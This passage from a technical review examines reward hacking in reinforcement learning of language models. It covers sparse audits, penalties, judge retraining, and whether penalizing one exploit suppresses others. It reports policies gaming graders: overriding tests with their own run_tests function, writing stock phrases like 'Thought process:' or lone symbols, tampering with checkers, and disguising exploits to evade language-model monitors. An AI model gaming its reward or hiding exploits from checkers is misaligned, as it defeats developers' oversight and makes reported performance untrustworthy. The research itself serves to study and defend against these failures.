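*When Self-Belief Misleads* provides separate evidence against spreading labels at random. Wang and colleagues, who use the policy's own majority vote as the judge, report these average accuracies on six mathematics tests:

| Source of labels | 1.7B policy | 4B policy | 8B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| True answers for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
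| True answers for a 20% chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| True answers for all | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

Labelling randomly chosen questions made almost no difference, because training continued to reinforce wrong majority answers to the other questions. Training only on the labelled questions worked better than training on all of them. CARE's gain thus comes partly from dropping questions on which the majority vote is unreliable, and partly from choosing which questions to label. The labels replaced the vote without any reweighting, so this experiment doesn't test an unbiased correction.

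Li and colleagues tried something similar in Countdown-Code, training only on the groups that low-pass-first audits had covered. This removed the exploit, but responses grew longer, and 34.4% of the answers to held-out problems were unusable, almost all because they reached the length limit.

Wong and colleagues replaced the expert with a language model that checked every response in the LeetCode environment and penalized suspected exploits. They trained for 400 steps, much longer than Li and colleagues, with ten seeds per setup. When Qwen3 235B did the checking, the policy still learned to exploit the grader in most runs, and it learned to make its exploits look innocent. It added explanations after the code in 29% of exploits, up from 5% without the penalty, and printed test cases with labels in 21%, also up from 5%.

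The pattern of the checkers' mistakes mattered more than their number. Wong and colleagues also simulated checkers that reversed the true verdict at random in 10% or 30% of cases. These suppressed exploits at least as well as real checkers with the same or better accuracy before training. With a 10% error rate, an exploit earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, and the policy could not change those averages by rewording its exploits.

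Stronger language models were harder to exploit as checkers. The policy solved 19.4% of test problems after training with GLM 5.1 as the checker and 12.7% after training with Qwen3 235B, although the two checkers had been about equally accurate before training. In another environment, where the policy writes biographies and the exploit is to invent facts, a stronger checker with a lower threshold and easier prompts cut the exploit rate by 86 percentage points. But small or infrequent penalties in the coding environment did not reduce exploits. Wong and colleagues conclude that the policy learned the exploit despite these penalties, without first needing to evade the checker.

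*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two language models, also provides some evidence from a large training run, in which an automated grader set the reward of confirmed exploits to zero before the trainer calculated advantages. The share of confirmed exploits stayed below 2% throughout training. This figure doesn't show how much the grader contributed, because the developers had also searched for exploitable tasks and repaired them beforehand. Nor does it show how many exploits the grader missed, since it covers only confirmed ones.

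### Conditions not yet tested

None of these experiments used human experts, so they don't test the effects of late verdicts or of exploits that fool people. The strong check was a program or a known answer in the tests of sparse audits, and a language model in the tests that checked every response. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested a strong check that is expensive or imperfect.

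The experiments also didn't test whether sparse audits can stop an exploit that starts in only one response out of a thousand. Moya and colleagues started with exploits in 39% of responses and Li and colleagues with about 25%, so the expert always had plenty to find. Runs of 20 rounds or 40 steps are also too short to show whether an exploit returns later, and the largest policy in these audit experiments had 4 billion parameters.

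None of these experiments tested audit rates near 1%. Moya and colleagues audited at least 25% of accepted responses, and Li and colleagues at least 10%. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* describes audits at rates as low as 2%, but those audits use larger reward models as the expert and apply a penalty instead of the corrected reward.

Existing results suggest how much harder a 1% audit rate would be. It would provide about 80 labels in 40 steps, judging by the LeetCode run in which low-pass-first audits failed at 10%, while the successful run with the fewest labels used 456. At the same rate in Countdown-Code, the unbiased reward correction would give a caught exploit a reward of −198.8 instead of −5.94, and the standard deviation of an exploit's reward would rise from 3.2 to 19.9.

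## Whether penalizing one exploit suppresses its variants

At a 1% audit rate, experts never see 99 out of 100 exploits. Audits can stop those exploits only if penalizing one response also makes similar responses less likely. This effect, called transfer, can extend to three kinds of response. Suppose a policy loses reward for overriding the tests on one programming problem. If the penalty transfers to new prompts, the policy also stops overriding the tests on other problems. If it transfers to reworded versions, the policy also stops overriding them with different code. If it transfers to different exploits, the policy also stops using exploits the expert never penalized, such as copying the expected outputs of visible tests into its program.

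All the sparse audit designs that succeeded in the earlier experiments rely on some transfer, since many exploits never reached an expert.

### How a penalty reaches unaudited exploits

A policy with two parameters and two exploits shows what can go wrong when, as Moya and colleagues warn, the gradient for audited exploits doesn't align with the one for all exploits. Suppose experts have audited only exploit A, whose probability rises fastest in the direction (1, 0). The correction moves the parameters by (−0.01, 0), which lowers A's probability by one percentage point. The effect on exploit B depends on B's own gradient:

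| Gradient of B | Change in A | Change in B | Change in all exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | −1.0 points | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| (0, 1) | −1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | −1.0 | +0.6 | −0.4 |
| (−1.2, 0.5) | −1.0 | +1.2 | +0.2 |

In the first row, the exploits share a feature, so penalizing A suppresses both. In the last row, exploits become more common overall even though every audit was accurate. These figures also leave out the judge's reward, which pushes B up in every row.

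Penalizing exploit A can make exploit B more likely even when the two share no parameters, because the probability A loses must go to other responses. For example, suppose a policy has a separate parameter for each of four responses and gives A 30%, B 10%, a correct response 20% and a rejected response 40%. A small training step against A gives about 5% of the lost probability to B, 19% to the correct response and 76% to the rejected one.

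Moya and colleagues conclude that partial audits can be enough if the two gradients stay aligned once the part that would slow the growth in acceptance is removed. They warn that the effect of a direction that opposes exploits at one point in training may weaken or reverse as the policy changes.

### New prompts

The evidence is strongest for transfer to new prompts. Li and colleagues tested their final LeetCode policies on 119 held-out problems, with 32 responses to each. Before the audits began, 14.9% of responses to these problems were exploits. After training with low-pass-first audits, the rates in the three seeds were 0.3%, 0.1% and 0.1%. With audits of random groups, they were 50.8%, 62.2% and 49.1%. Both exploitation and its suppression therefore carried over to new problems.

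A response can also override the tests without being an exploit. If a program defines its own run_tests function but would have passed the real tests, the expert label is "correct". Li and colleagues call any response that defines its own tests an attempt, whether or not the program works. They counted attempts on another 353 unused problems, which they sorted by how often the starting policy solved them:

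| Policy | Problems | Exploits | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before audits | hardest third | 7.7% | 30.3% |
| Before audits | easiest third | 0.0% | 15.1% |
| Random groups | hardest third | 31.8% | 94.0% |
| Random groups | easiest third | 1.9% | 98.6% |
| Low-pass-first | hardest third | 0.04% | 0.19% |
| Low-pass-first | easiest third | 0.00% | 0.02% |

With random audits, the policy overrode the tests on nearly every problem. The exploit rate on easy problems was low only because the programs usually worked anyway. A developer who measured exploits only on easy problems would have missed this behavior almost entirely.

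The last row is also encouraging for low-pass-first audits. Experts check groups on easy problems last because these tend to have many passes, yet exploit attempts on those problems almost disappeared. At least over 40 training steps, the policy did not reserve the exploit for the prompts least likely to be audited. However, all the problems come from one collection, and every prompt offers the same opportunity to override the tests.

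### Correct responses that keep the habit alive

Training can reinforce these attempts when they accompany correct answers. If a working program comes with its own tests, the training update makes both the program and the tests more likely. On a harder problem where the program fails, the same habit of adding tests produces an exploit.

Wong and colleagues compared two ways of using a checker that flags exploits. One penalizes the flagged responses, and the other, called screening, leaves them out of the update. In a small set of runs with a perfect checker, penalties kept the exploit rate near zero. With screening, it rose to 0.9% even though no exploit contributed to any update, because exploit attempts continued to spread through correct responses. With less accurate checkers, the exploit rate rose above 20% in four of the screening runs and one of the penalty runs.

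The size of the penalty matters for the same reason. Suppose an expert checks every accepted response and a caught exploit earns the failure reward. A correct program then earns 3.5 and a wrong one 0.5, whether or not it overrides the tests with its own, so the reward does not directly discourage the exploit. Under the reflected penalty of −2.5, overriding the tests lowers the reward by 3 points whenever the program is wrong.

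The results of Li and colleagues fit this account. With full audits, attempts made up 43.0%, 1.8% and 15.1% of responses at the end of training in the three seeds under the failure reward, and at most 0.12% under the reflected penalty. The standard audit correction has a weakness here because it targets the expert label, and even a perfect estimate of that label can leave in place a habit that becomes an exploit on the next hard problem.

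### Reworded versions

The same counts provide some evidence that penalizing one version of an exploit also suppresses reworded versions. A policy can write a run_tests function in many ways. Wong and colleagues saw it use several, and Li and colleagues counted every version as an attempt. With low-pass-first audits, experts checked only about 13% of all responses, but attempts of any kind fell to between 0.1% and 0.4% of training responses in the last ten steps, so the policy did not switch to a different way of writing the function.

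The policy also had little reason to reword its exploits, because the expert in these experiments runs the real tests and rewording never changes the verdict. Rewording can help when the check depends on how a response reads, as with the innocent-looking explanations that Wong and colleagues' policies learned to add. In general, optimizing a policy against a detector can make misbehavior harder to see.

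A penalty on one version of an exploit therefore transfers to reworded versions only if the expert recognizes the new version and the gradients are similar enough that penalizing one version makes the others less likely. The LeetCode environment meets both conditions because all the versions define a function with the same name, which appears in the prompt.

### Different exploits of the same judge

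Lyu and colleagues tested what happens when a trainer blocks one exploit and leaves the others available. They repeated four of their runs on hard mathematics problems, keeping the judge, starting policy and random seed unchanged but adding a rule that rejected one pattern of worthless answer.

In two of the runs, blocking the pattern that the judge accepted most often made no difference, because the policy had exploited a different pattern in the original run and exploited it again. In the other two, blocking the pattern that the policy had originally exploited delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps, and the policy then exploited another pattern.

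Blocking a pattern has the same effect on the reward as auditing every example of it and giving each one the failure reward. If those rejections taught the policy to avoid worthless answers in general, the effect was too weak to stop it from exploiting the judge. However, the policy had little chance to learn this, because at most a few percent of its initial responses contained the blocked pattern.

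A second exploit can also take over without any blocking. In three of the six runs with two planted patterns, the pattern that lost the initial race later replaced the winner:

| Judge | First exploit (share accepted) | Onset | Later exploit (share accepted) | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority (61%) | step 50 | Claim of an unstated proof (90%) | step 70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | A lone opening brace (69%) | step 40 | "Thought process:" (86%) | step 50 |
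| Qwen2.5-7B | A lone opening brace (69%) | step 40 | "Thought process:" (86%) | step 170 |

The later pattern started with lower exposure because the policy seldom wrote it, but the judge accepted it more often. The same was true in all six runs that had a later exploit, including three with other designs.

GRPO's baseline explains the order. If the judge accepts a share q of all responses in a group and a share f of those with a certain pattern, the pattern's average normalized advantage is about

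(f − q) / √(q(1 − q))

At the start of the first run in the table, q was about 22%. Claims of an unstated proof had a higher average advantage than claims of authority (+1.64 versus +0.94), but claims of authority spread first because the policy wrote many more of them. Once claims of authority fill most of each group, q approaches 61% and their advantage is about zero, while claims of an unstated proof still have an advantage of +0.59. In another run with the same two patterns, claims of an unstated proof had already disappeared from the policy's responses, so they could not replace claims of authority.

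The formula also suggests that suppressing the leading exploit can strengthen other exploits. A third pattern that the judge accepts 30% of the time has an average advantage of −0.64 while claims of authority dominate, but this rises to +0.19 if audits remove those claims and q returns to 22%. The effect is smaller if the policy has learned to solve more problems in the meantime, because correct answers also raise q.

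Exploits of learned reward models can be even more varied. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to act as a counselor, using a reward model based on psychologists' preferences. Every five steps, a language model read 32 responses and could add one penalty for a pattern the reward model seemed to overrate. A smaller model then checked every response against all active penalties.

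In 200 steps, the method produced 20 penalties. Without any penalties, the share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With the method, it grew in the same way despite penalties on other patterns, until a new penalty covered it explicitly. By the end, replies still contained nearly two of the 20 patterns on average, compared with more than four without penalties. Many of these patterns are harmless in a single reply and become a problem only when repeated across replies, so an expert who audits one reply at a time might not object to them.

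Random audits have an advantage over both of these methods because an expert judges each response on its merits instead of looking for a listed pattern. The same audits can therefore catch a new exploit that replaces an old one. But if penalizing one exploit doesn't suppress others, each new exploit can again spread before the audits catch it.

### Evidence that exploitation generalizes

Training a policy to use some exploits can make it use others. If the effects of penalties spread in the same way, penalizing some exploits might also suppress the rest.

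In Anthropic's *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They first trained a model on synthetic documents that described all 52 errors as real. This alone hardly changed how often the model exploited them. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of the errors and removed examples where the other five could apply. The model began to exploit those five as well.

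The model also exploited errors it had only just read about. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, including one reporting that reward models favor code blocks. When asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in a code block.

*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Training on pairs of high-reward and low-reward responses again led the model to exploit the five held-out errors, while training only on high-reward examples generalized less well. The paper also reports an internal feature active during several unrelated exploits, such as adding needless decimals to numbers and recommending films. A penalty that weakened such a feature could suppress many exploits at once. But the feature also responds to chemistry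 and technology text, so it does not represent exploitation alone.

Both models had an unusual advantage because their training documents grouped the errors together as things that reward models score highly. A policy that discovers a blind spot by trial and error has no such description, and may not represent the blind spot as a mistake by the judge.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found generalization without such documents. They fine-tuned models on solutions to arithmetic puzzles, about 1.2% of which were exploits, and then used reinforcement learning with a checker that the models could tamper with. Afterward, they tested the models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, with up to three visible tests per problem. Among programs that passed the visible tests, the share that copied the expected outputs or used similar shortcuts rose from 3% to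 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had learned to override the checker in the puzzles, so it used a different exploit on HumanEval.

Penalizing exploits during the puzzle training also reduced shortcuts on coding problems. As Khalifa and colleagues increased the penalty, the share of shortcuts by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. Even under the largest penalty, an exploit in the puzzles earned a quarter of the reward for a correct solution.

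*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports partial transfer between less similar behaviors. Training a policy to exploit a judge through sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) raised its rate of gaming code tests from 4.2% to 28.3%. A defense trained on sycophancy lowered the rate of gaming code tests from 61.3% to 48.2%.

### What a penalty teaches

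A penalty might teach a policy the general rule "do not exploit the judge" or only the narrow rule "do not use this pattern". The LeetCode results fit either rule, because Li and colleagues measured only one exploit there, overriding the tests.

The HumanEval results are the best evidence for the general rule, but the penalty may only have limited how much exploitation Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct learned in the puzzles, which left less of it to generalize. The model took shortcuts in 3% of its passing programs before any of this training, and in 15% after training with the penalty. To show that a penalty teaches a general rule, an experiment would have to reduce an unpenalized exploit below its rate before the penalty.

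Policies replaced a penalized exploit with a different one, which suggests that they learned a narrow rule against the first exploit. But the judges used by Lyu and colleagues and by Baldo and colleagues kept rewarding exploits that nobody had penalized, so a policy could have learned some general reluctance to exploit the judge and then lost it because of those rewards. The practical result is the same for a trainer, whose judge will also keep rewarding undiscovered exploits. The narrow rule is therefore the safer assumption when deciding how many audits to pay for.

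Whether penalizing one exploit suppresses its variants may also depend on the policy. Lyu and colleagues' policy had 1.5 billion parameters and exploited its judges with stock phrases and stray symbols, which may have little in common in the model's internal representations. If a larger model represents several tricks as ways to fool a grader, penalizing one may be more likely to suppress the others.

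An experiment could separate the two rules by offering two exploits and penalizing only one. The puzzles of Khalifa and colleagues are suitable, because a policy can either override the checker or change the target number in its own solution file. Their models usually settled on one of the two. The experimenter would start with a policy that does each in about 10% of its responses, and then train two copies:

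1. For the first copy, the expert penalizes every response that overrides the checker.
2. For the second copy, the trainer leaves those responses out of the update.
3. For both copies, the trainer also leaves out every response that changes the target, so neither copy gains or loses reward for doing so.

The experimenter would then count target changes on new puzzles. If the penalty teaches the general rule, the first copy should change the target less often than the second, and less often than it did at the start. If the penalty teaches only the narrow rule, the two copies should change the target about equally often. To test whether any reduction lasts, the experimenter could let target changes earn the judge's reward again and compare how quickly the exploit spreads in each copy. The comparison needs several seeds because runs with the same audit design can end with very different exploit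 rates.

Both exploits involve changing the files, so a policy could also learn the intermediate rule "do not tamper with the files". Testing the two copies on HumanEval would distinguish that rule from a general one, because the shortcut there is to copy expected outputs into an otherwise ordinary program.

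## Retraining the judge on audit labels or using them only to correct rewards

Using an audit label only to correct a reward leaves the judge unchanged. If penalizing one exploit doesn't also discourage its variants, the judge will keep rewarding them and experts will have to keep catching them. Retraining the judge on the label may also teach it to give later exploits of the same kind low scores before any expert sees them.

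### What twenty audited exploits can do

Suppose a policy writes 2,000 exploits during training, each of which the judge scores 1 and an expert would label 0. At a 1% audit rate, experts find about 20 of them.

If the trainer uses the labels to correct rewards, the 20 audited exploits earn −99 each, which together cancel the rewards of the other 1,980. The correction doesn't carry over to the next 2,000 exploits, which earn +1 each until experts audit another 20.

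The effect of retraining the judge on the labels depends on what it learns from them. The new judge might accept only 10% of the exploits if they share an obvious feature, or still accept 90% if it learns little beyond the wording of the 20 examples. The trainer can also retrain the judge and then correct its new scores with fresh audits. The table shows the reward for the next 2,000 exploits if the policy keeps writing the same mix. The noise is the standard deviation of their average reward due to the random choice of which outputs to audit.

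| Use of the labels | Exploits the judge accepts | Average reward | Noise | Further exploits audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction only | 100% | 0 | 0.22 | 20 |
| Retraining only | 10% | +0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Retraining only | 90% | +0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 10% | 0 | 0.07 | 20 |
| Both | 90% | 0 | 0.21 | 20 |

A corrected reward can be used in the next policy update as soon as the expert returns a verdict. Retraining the judge takes longer, but the retrained judge then gives a lower reward to every exploit it has learned to recognize, whether or not an expert audited it.

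Using audit labels only to correct rewards adds noise that can average out over many small updates. A retrained judge's remaining mistakes, however, are the same at every step, and the policy can learn to produce outputs that trigger them.

An average reward of +0.10 for exploits may be low enough to reduce them at first, since they decline wherever the other responses in their group earn more. But the tenth that the judge still accepts is unlikely to be random. If those exploits share a feature, the judge may accept every exploit that has it, and the policy can learn to write only that kind.

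Correcting rewards depends on the policy generalizing from one penalized text to similar ones, while retraining depends on the judge generalizing from the labeled examples. The trainer can test the retrained judge before using it, but twenty examples don't allow much of a test. If the trainer holds back ten exploits and the new judge rejects all ten, it could still be accepting up to 26% of such exploits (the 95% upper limit). The judge might also learn too broad a rule, such as rejecting every confident answer, and so reject correct responses.

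### Retraining on known failures

Someone who recognizes the pattern in a few audited exploits can often produce thousands more examples without an expert. Zhao and colleagues did this after stock phrases had made their training run collapse. They sampled 20,000 questions from a set of 160,000 graded responses and had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically announces what the solution will do. Since such a sentence doesn't answer the question, they could label all 20,000 as wrong automatically. They fine-tuned two judges, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, on the original data plus these examples.

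None of the ten test phrases appeared among the negative examples added to the training data. On a set of open-domain reasoning questions, a 7-billion-parameter judge fine-tuned on the original data alone accepted "Thought process:" 10.9% of the time and a single space 11.5% of the time. The hardened judge of the same size accepted them 2.0% and 0.1% of the time. Both judges agreed equally well with GPT-4o on ordinary responses (a kappa of 0.91), so the added examples had not made the hardened judge too strict. The larger hardened judge still accepted a lone comma 5.1% of the time. These tests use fixed phrases, which are easier for a judge to handle than a policy that keeps producing new ones.

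*ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) deliberately searches for failures. A language model composes deceptive requests from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic, and writes one harmful and one safe reply to each. The search records cases where the policy answers harmfully, the judge overrates a harmful reply, or both. The trainer first retrains the judge on the pairs it misjudged, then trains the policy with the repaired judge.

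The judge's accuracy on a set of adversarial instructions rose from 78.7% to 94.8%, while its scores for general chat and reasoning changed by less than half a point. Its accuracy on harmless requests that look dangerous fell slightly, from 95.2% to 93.4%. The share of the search's attempts that exposed a failure fell from 63.5% before the repair to 4.3% after it. Both of these figures come from the same kind of search, so they are weak evidence about failures that it seldom generates.

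Repairing the judge as well as the policy seems to have helped. When Liang and colleagues trained the policy on 3,000 discovered failures but kept the original judge, 86% of its replies on HarmBench, a safety test, were fully safe. When they also repaired the judge, the share was 91% with 2,000 failures and 95% with 4,000. Language models supplied the labels, but in a small sample, three human reviewers agreed with the automated grader on 96% of the responses it had marked unsafe.

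A trainer can retrain the judge without new labels. The labelled pairs usually come from the starting policy, so they become less representative of the policy's responses as it changes. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) correct for this in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* by giving more weight to pairs that the current policy is more likely to write than the starting policy was. If the current policy is three times as likely as the starting one to write the preferred response and twice as likely to write the other, the pair's weight is 3 × 2 = 6. They retrain the judge with these weights, continue training the policy, and repeat.

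On a summarization task with a 1-billion-parameter policy, a larger reward model scored the policy's summaries above reference summaries 62.9% of the time after standard training, 71.4% after the judge was retrained once, and 73.6% after it was retrained twice. On a chatbot task the gain was smaller, from 21.3% to 24.5%. Weights that multiply probabilities over whole responses can be very large, so Ackermann and colleagues raise them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. This limits the variance but brings back some of the bias. Reweighting also can't help with exploits that are absent from the labelled data, so a fresh audit adds the most in those cases.

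*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* leaves the judge unchanged and trains a second network to detect undeserved scores. A copy of the starting policy learns to earn high scores while evading this detector. The detector takes the judge's internal activations as input and learns to distinguish the copy's responses from ones that people preferred. Every response from the copy counts as an exploit, with no expert review. The real policy's reward is the judge's score multiplied by a power of the detector's confidence that the response is genuine.

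In a test, the detector's average confidence was 0.82 for genuine responses and 0.19 for exploits. With a power of 2, a score of 1 would shrink to 0.67 for a typical genuine response and 0.04 for a typical exploit. The method therefore lowers the scores of exploits a great deal, but it isn't designed to match the expert label. It cut the rate of gaming code tests from 61.3% to 19.6% and of sycophancy from 72.4% to 38.4%, close to the 36.2% before reinforcement learning. Detection carried over poorly between these two behaviors. A detector trained on sycophancy had an AUC of 0.58 on code gaming, barely better than chance.

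### Retraining in rounds

Repairing the judge once addresses only the exploits known at the time. To keep up with new ones, the trainer has to repeatedly collect labels on the current policy's outputs and retrain the judge. Wolf and colleagues tested how best to do this retraining in their four-round experiment. The policy had 410 million parameters, and most judges had 70 million. A fixed reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied 1,000 new comparisons in each round.

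Judges trained on the comparisons from every round did better than judges trained on only the latest comparisons or on a sample of constant size. Averaging the scores of old and new judges did not clearly improve on using the newest judge alone, at least with the smaller judges.

Results also depended on which policy each round started from. Policies restarted from the original model improved in every round. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, with the same data sampling, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average expert reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth. Repairing the judge did not undo what the policy had already learned. Restarting from the original model avoids this problem but discards the policy's training from earlier rounds.

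Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, give a reason why retraining may never catch up. Their account goes as follows:

1. The judge's score is the true value of a response plus an error.
2. The policy update follows the sum, so it moves the policy toward responses that the judge overrates as well as toward good ones. Overrating is most likely where the judge has few training examples.
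3. Experts label the new responses, and the judge learns to score them lower.
4. By then the policy has moved on to other responses that the judge has not learned to score, and the cycle repeats.

They also make the stronger claim that retraining on exploits reinforces the judge's errors. The four steps hold without this claim, as long as each repair comes too late.

Gauthier and colleagues compare this in theory with a policy that accounts for the retraining. Such a policy would maximize the judge's score plus a term for how training the judge on a response would change the policy's future scores. Overrated responses do badly on that second term because labelling them lowers the judge's later scores. Ordinary training ignores the term. The proof assumes that the judge's training has a single best solution, which isn't true of neural networks. When they checked this condition at 81 points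 in the training of their own small judge, it failed at every one.

A simulation demonstrated the collapse. In each round, the policy chose a point in ten-dimensional space, and the point's true value was highest at one target. The judge, a small network with two layers of 32 units, was retrained over 4,000 rounds. Each round added five labelled points, and the judge kept only the latest 50. The policy first approached the target and then drifted away.

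Using a bigger judge, with 256 units per layer, and keeping all the labelled points largely prevented this collapse. Keeping only the latest 500 points did not reliably help. A judge that is too small, or is no longer trained on old examples, may correct errors in one region by introducing errors in another. Keeping every label is also consistent with the result of Wolf and colleagues. The evidence is weaker for language models because nobody can list all the responses a judge might misjudge.

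### A more accurate judge can be easier to exploit

Retraining usually aims to make the judge more accurate on labelled responses, but accuracy is a poor guide to whether a policy can exploit the judge. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems. A rule-based checker graded each answer, and a language model then re-graded the answers the checker had rejected. For this second step, they compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a version they had fine-tuned for the task.

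Among answers that the rules had not accepted, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers the judge recognized from 49% to 62%, and the share of its acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. But after about 450 training iterations, the policy began to exploit the fine-tuned judge by writing a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or long stretches of gibberish. The reward jumped while GPT-4o's ratings of the same responses fell. The policy trained with the original judge did not exploit it, and its best average score on six tests was 57.3%, compared with 55.6% with the fine-tuned judge and 55.0% with the rules alone.

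The original model was not safe either, since in separate tests it accepted meaningless symbols 23.6% of the time, compared with 29.5% after fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to discover the original model's flaws. Fine-tuning also does not always do harm. When they trained a policy with a fine-tuned model that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout.

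Lyu and colleagues similarly found that the policy exploited a retrained judge in more runs than the less accurate original. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, added examples of the failure itself. Audits of the current policy supply such examples once an exploit is common enough to appear in them. Before then, retraining on audit labels mostly teaches the judge about ordinary mistakes, and may create a blind spot that no label covers.

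### Losing the fixed yardstick

Retraining also makes the judge's scores hard to compare over time. Suppose a judge accepts 70% of responses, but audits show that only 40% of all responses are correct. After retraining and further policy training, the new judge accepts 50%, and 45% of all responses are correct. The training reward has fallen by 20 percentage points even though the policy has improved, so a trainer who watched only the reward would think the policy had got worse.

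Scores from learned reward models are even harder to compare, because the training data determine only the differences between scores. A new judge could give every response a score 3 points higher and fit the same comparisons equally well.

The training algorithm also stores information about the old judge, so Ackermann and colleagues reset both the network that predicts rewards and the optimizer's running averages whenever they switch judges. *Adversarial Reward Auditing* keeps the detector frozen during policy training because updating it would change the policy's objective during training.

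Wolf and colleagues could track progress across rounds because their expert never changed. A trainer with human experts can do the same by having them label a random sample of responses under the same instructions each round. The average corrected reward estimates the experts' average label whichever judge is in use, so continuing the audits after retraining keeps results comparable across rounds.

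### Retraining to shrink the correction

The two uses work well together. Retraining brings the judge's scores closer to the expert labels, which makes the correction less noisy. On average, the correction removes the retrained judge's remaining error, including any that retraining introduced. If the new judge turns out like Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned model, the expected reward is still right, but the trainer must again rely on rare, large penalties for the new exploit.

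The amount of noise depends on the form of the judge's remaining errors. Two retrained judges may both give exploits an average score of 0.1:

| Retrained judge | Reward of a caught exploit | Average variance per exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every exploit 0.1 | −9.9 | 0.99 |
| Gives 1 to a tenth of exploits and 0 to the rest | −99 (if it scored 1) | 9.9 |

The noise in the correction depends on the square of the judge's error, so many small errors are less harmful than a few large ones. When a judge can output the probability that a response is correct, using that probability as the score makes the correction less noisy than using a yes-or-no verdict.

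### Using the same label twice

Using the same audit verdicts both to retrain the judge and to correct its rewards can bias those rewards. Suppose the trainer audits 1% of a batch of responses, retrains the judge on the verdicts, and rescores the same batch with the retrained judge before updating the policy. If the trainer then corrects the new scores with the same verdicts, the expected reward is no longer correct.

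The correction works because the judge's score is a fixed number when the trainer draws Z. Here the score depends on Z, since an audited response helped to train the judge that scores it. Let J(in) be the new judge's score for a response if its own label was in the training data, and J(out) its score if not. The expected reward is

ρ × [J(in) + (G − J(in))/ρ] + (1 − ρ) × J(out) = G + (1 − ρ)(J(out) − J(in))

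The second term is the bias. For an exploit with an expert label of 0 and a 1% audit rate, it depends on how well the judge generalizes:

| What the judge learns | J(out) | J(in) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the audited texts | 1 | 0 | +0.99 |
| Part of the pattern | 0.4 | 0.1 | +0.30 |
| The whole pattern | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

In the first row, the judge has memorized the audited exploits and now scores them correctly. This leaves no gap between its scores and the audit labels to multiply by 100, so the unaudited exploits keep their full reward. The judge appears perfect on the audits because the trainer tested it on the same examples used to train it.

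Sample splitting avoids this bias. The trainer divides the batch into two random halves, A and B, and trains one judge on the audits from each. The judge trained on A scores the responses in B, and the judge trained on B scores those in A. A response's own label then never affects its score, so J(in) and J(out) are the same. Every label is still used both to train a judge and to correct rewards, but for different responses.

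Splitting the responses into two parts leaves each judge only half the labels to learn from, including about 10 of the 20 audited exploits. With five parts, each judge would learn from about 16 exploits, but the trainer would have to train five judges. If a single draw decides whether experts audit a whole group of responses, the group must stay in one part. Otherwise, the audit of one response would reveal that the others in its group were audited too, and the scores would again depend on the draw.

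Splitting by time is simpler. The trainer retrains the judge on past audits and uses it only for responses written afterward, with a fresh audit draw for each. This needs just one judge, which can learn from every earlier label. The drawback is that the current batch benefits from its own audits only through the correction.

### Evidence on the combination

None of these experiments compares retraining plus an audit correction with each method alone at the same label budget. Gauthier and colleagues come closest, proposing to subtract a penalty from the judge's score while retraining continues. The simplest penalty is the judge's error multiplied by a factor that reflects both the chosen penalty strength and how much training the judge on a response would change that response's score. When this factor is 1, the reward equals the expert label, as it would under an audit correction with every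 response audited.

They tested the penalty on a 1-billion-parameter language model for 500 steps. At each step the policy generated eight candidates, and training reinforced the one with the best score. Another language model compared the final policies' answers to 817 questions about common misconceptions. The policy trained using both retraining and the penalty won 440 comparisons, the one trained using retraining alone won 256, and 121 were ties.

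This suggests that correcting a judge can help even while the trainer keeps retraining it, but the two methods used very different numbers of labels. The penalty used the expert's preferences on all eight candidates, while retraining alone needed a label only for the chosen one. A version that estimated the judge's error from the judge's recent changes needed no extra labels, but its advantage was much smaller, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. The comparison used a single random seed, and the "expert" was a small language model that rated responses by the probability it assigned them, which is very different from a specialist's judgment.

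A fair test of using audit labels for both correction and retraining against correction alone would need no additional labels. After using a label to correct a reward, the trainer can reuse it to retrain the judge for later responses, which takes only extra computing time. Retraining alone is harder to beat, because all of its audits could go to the responses most useful for teaching the judge, while correction needs some audits of responses chosen at random from everything the policy writes.
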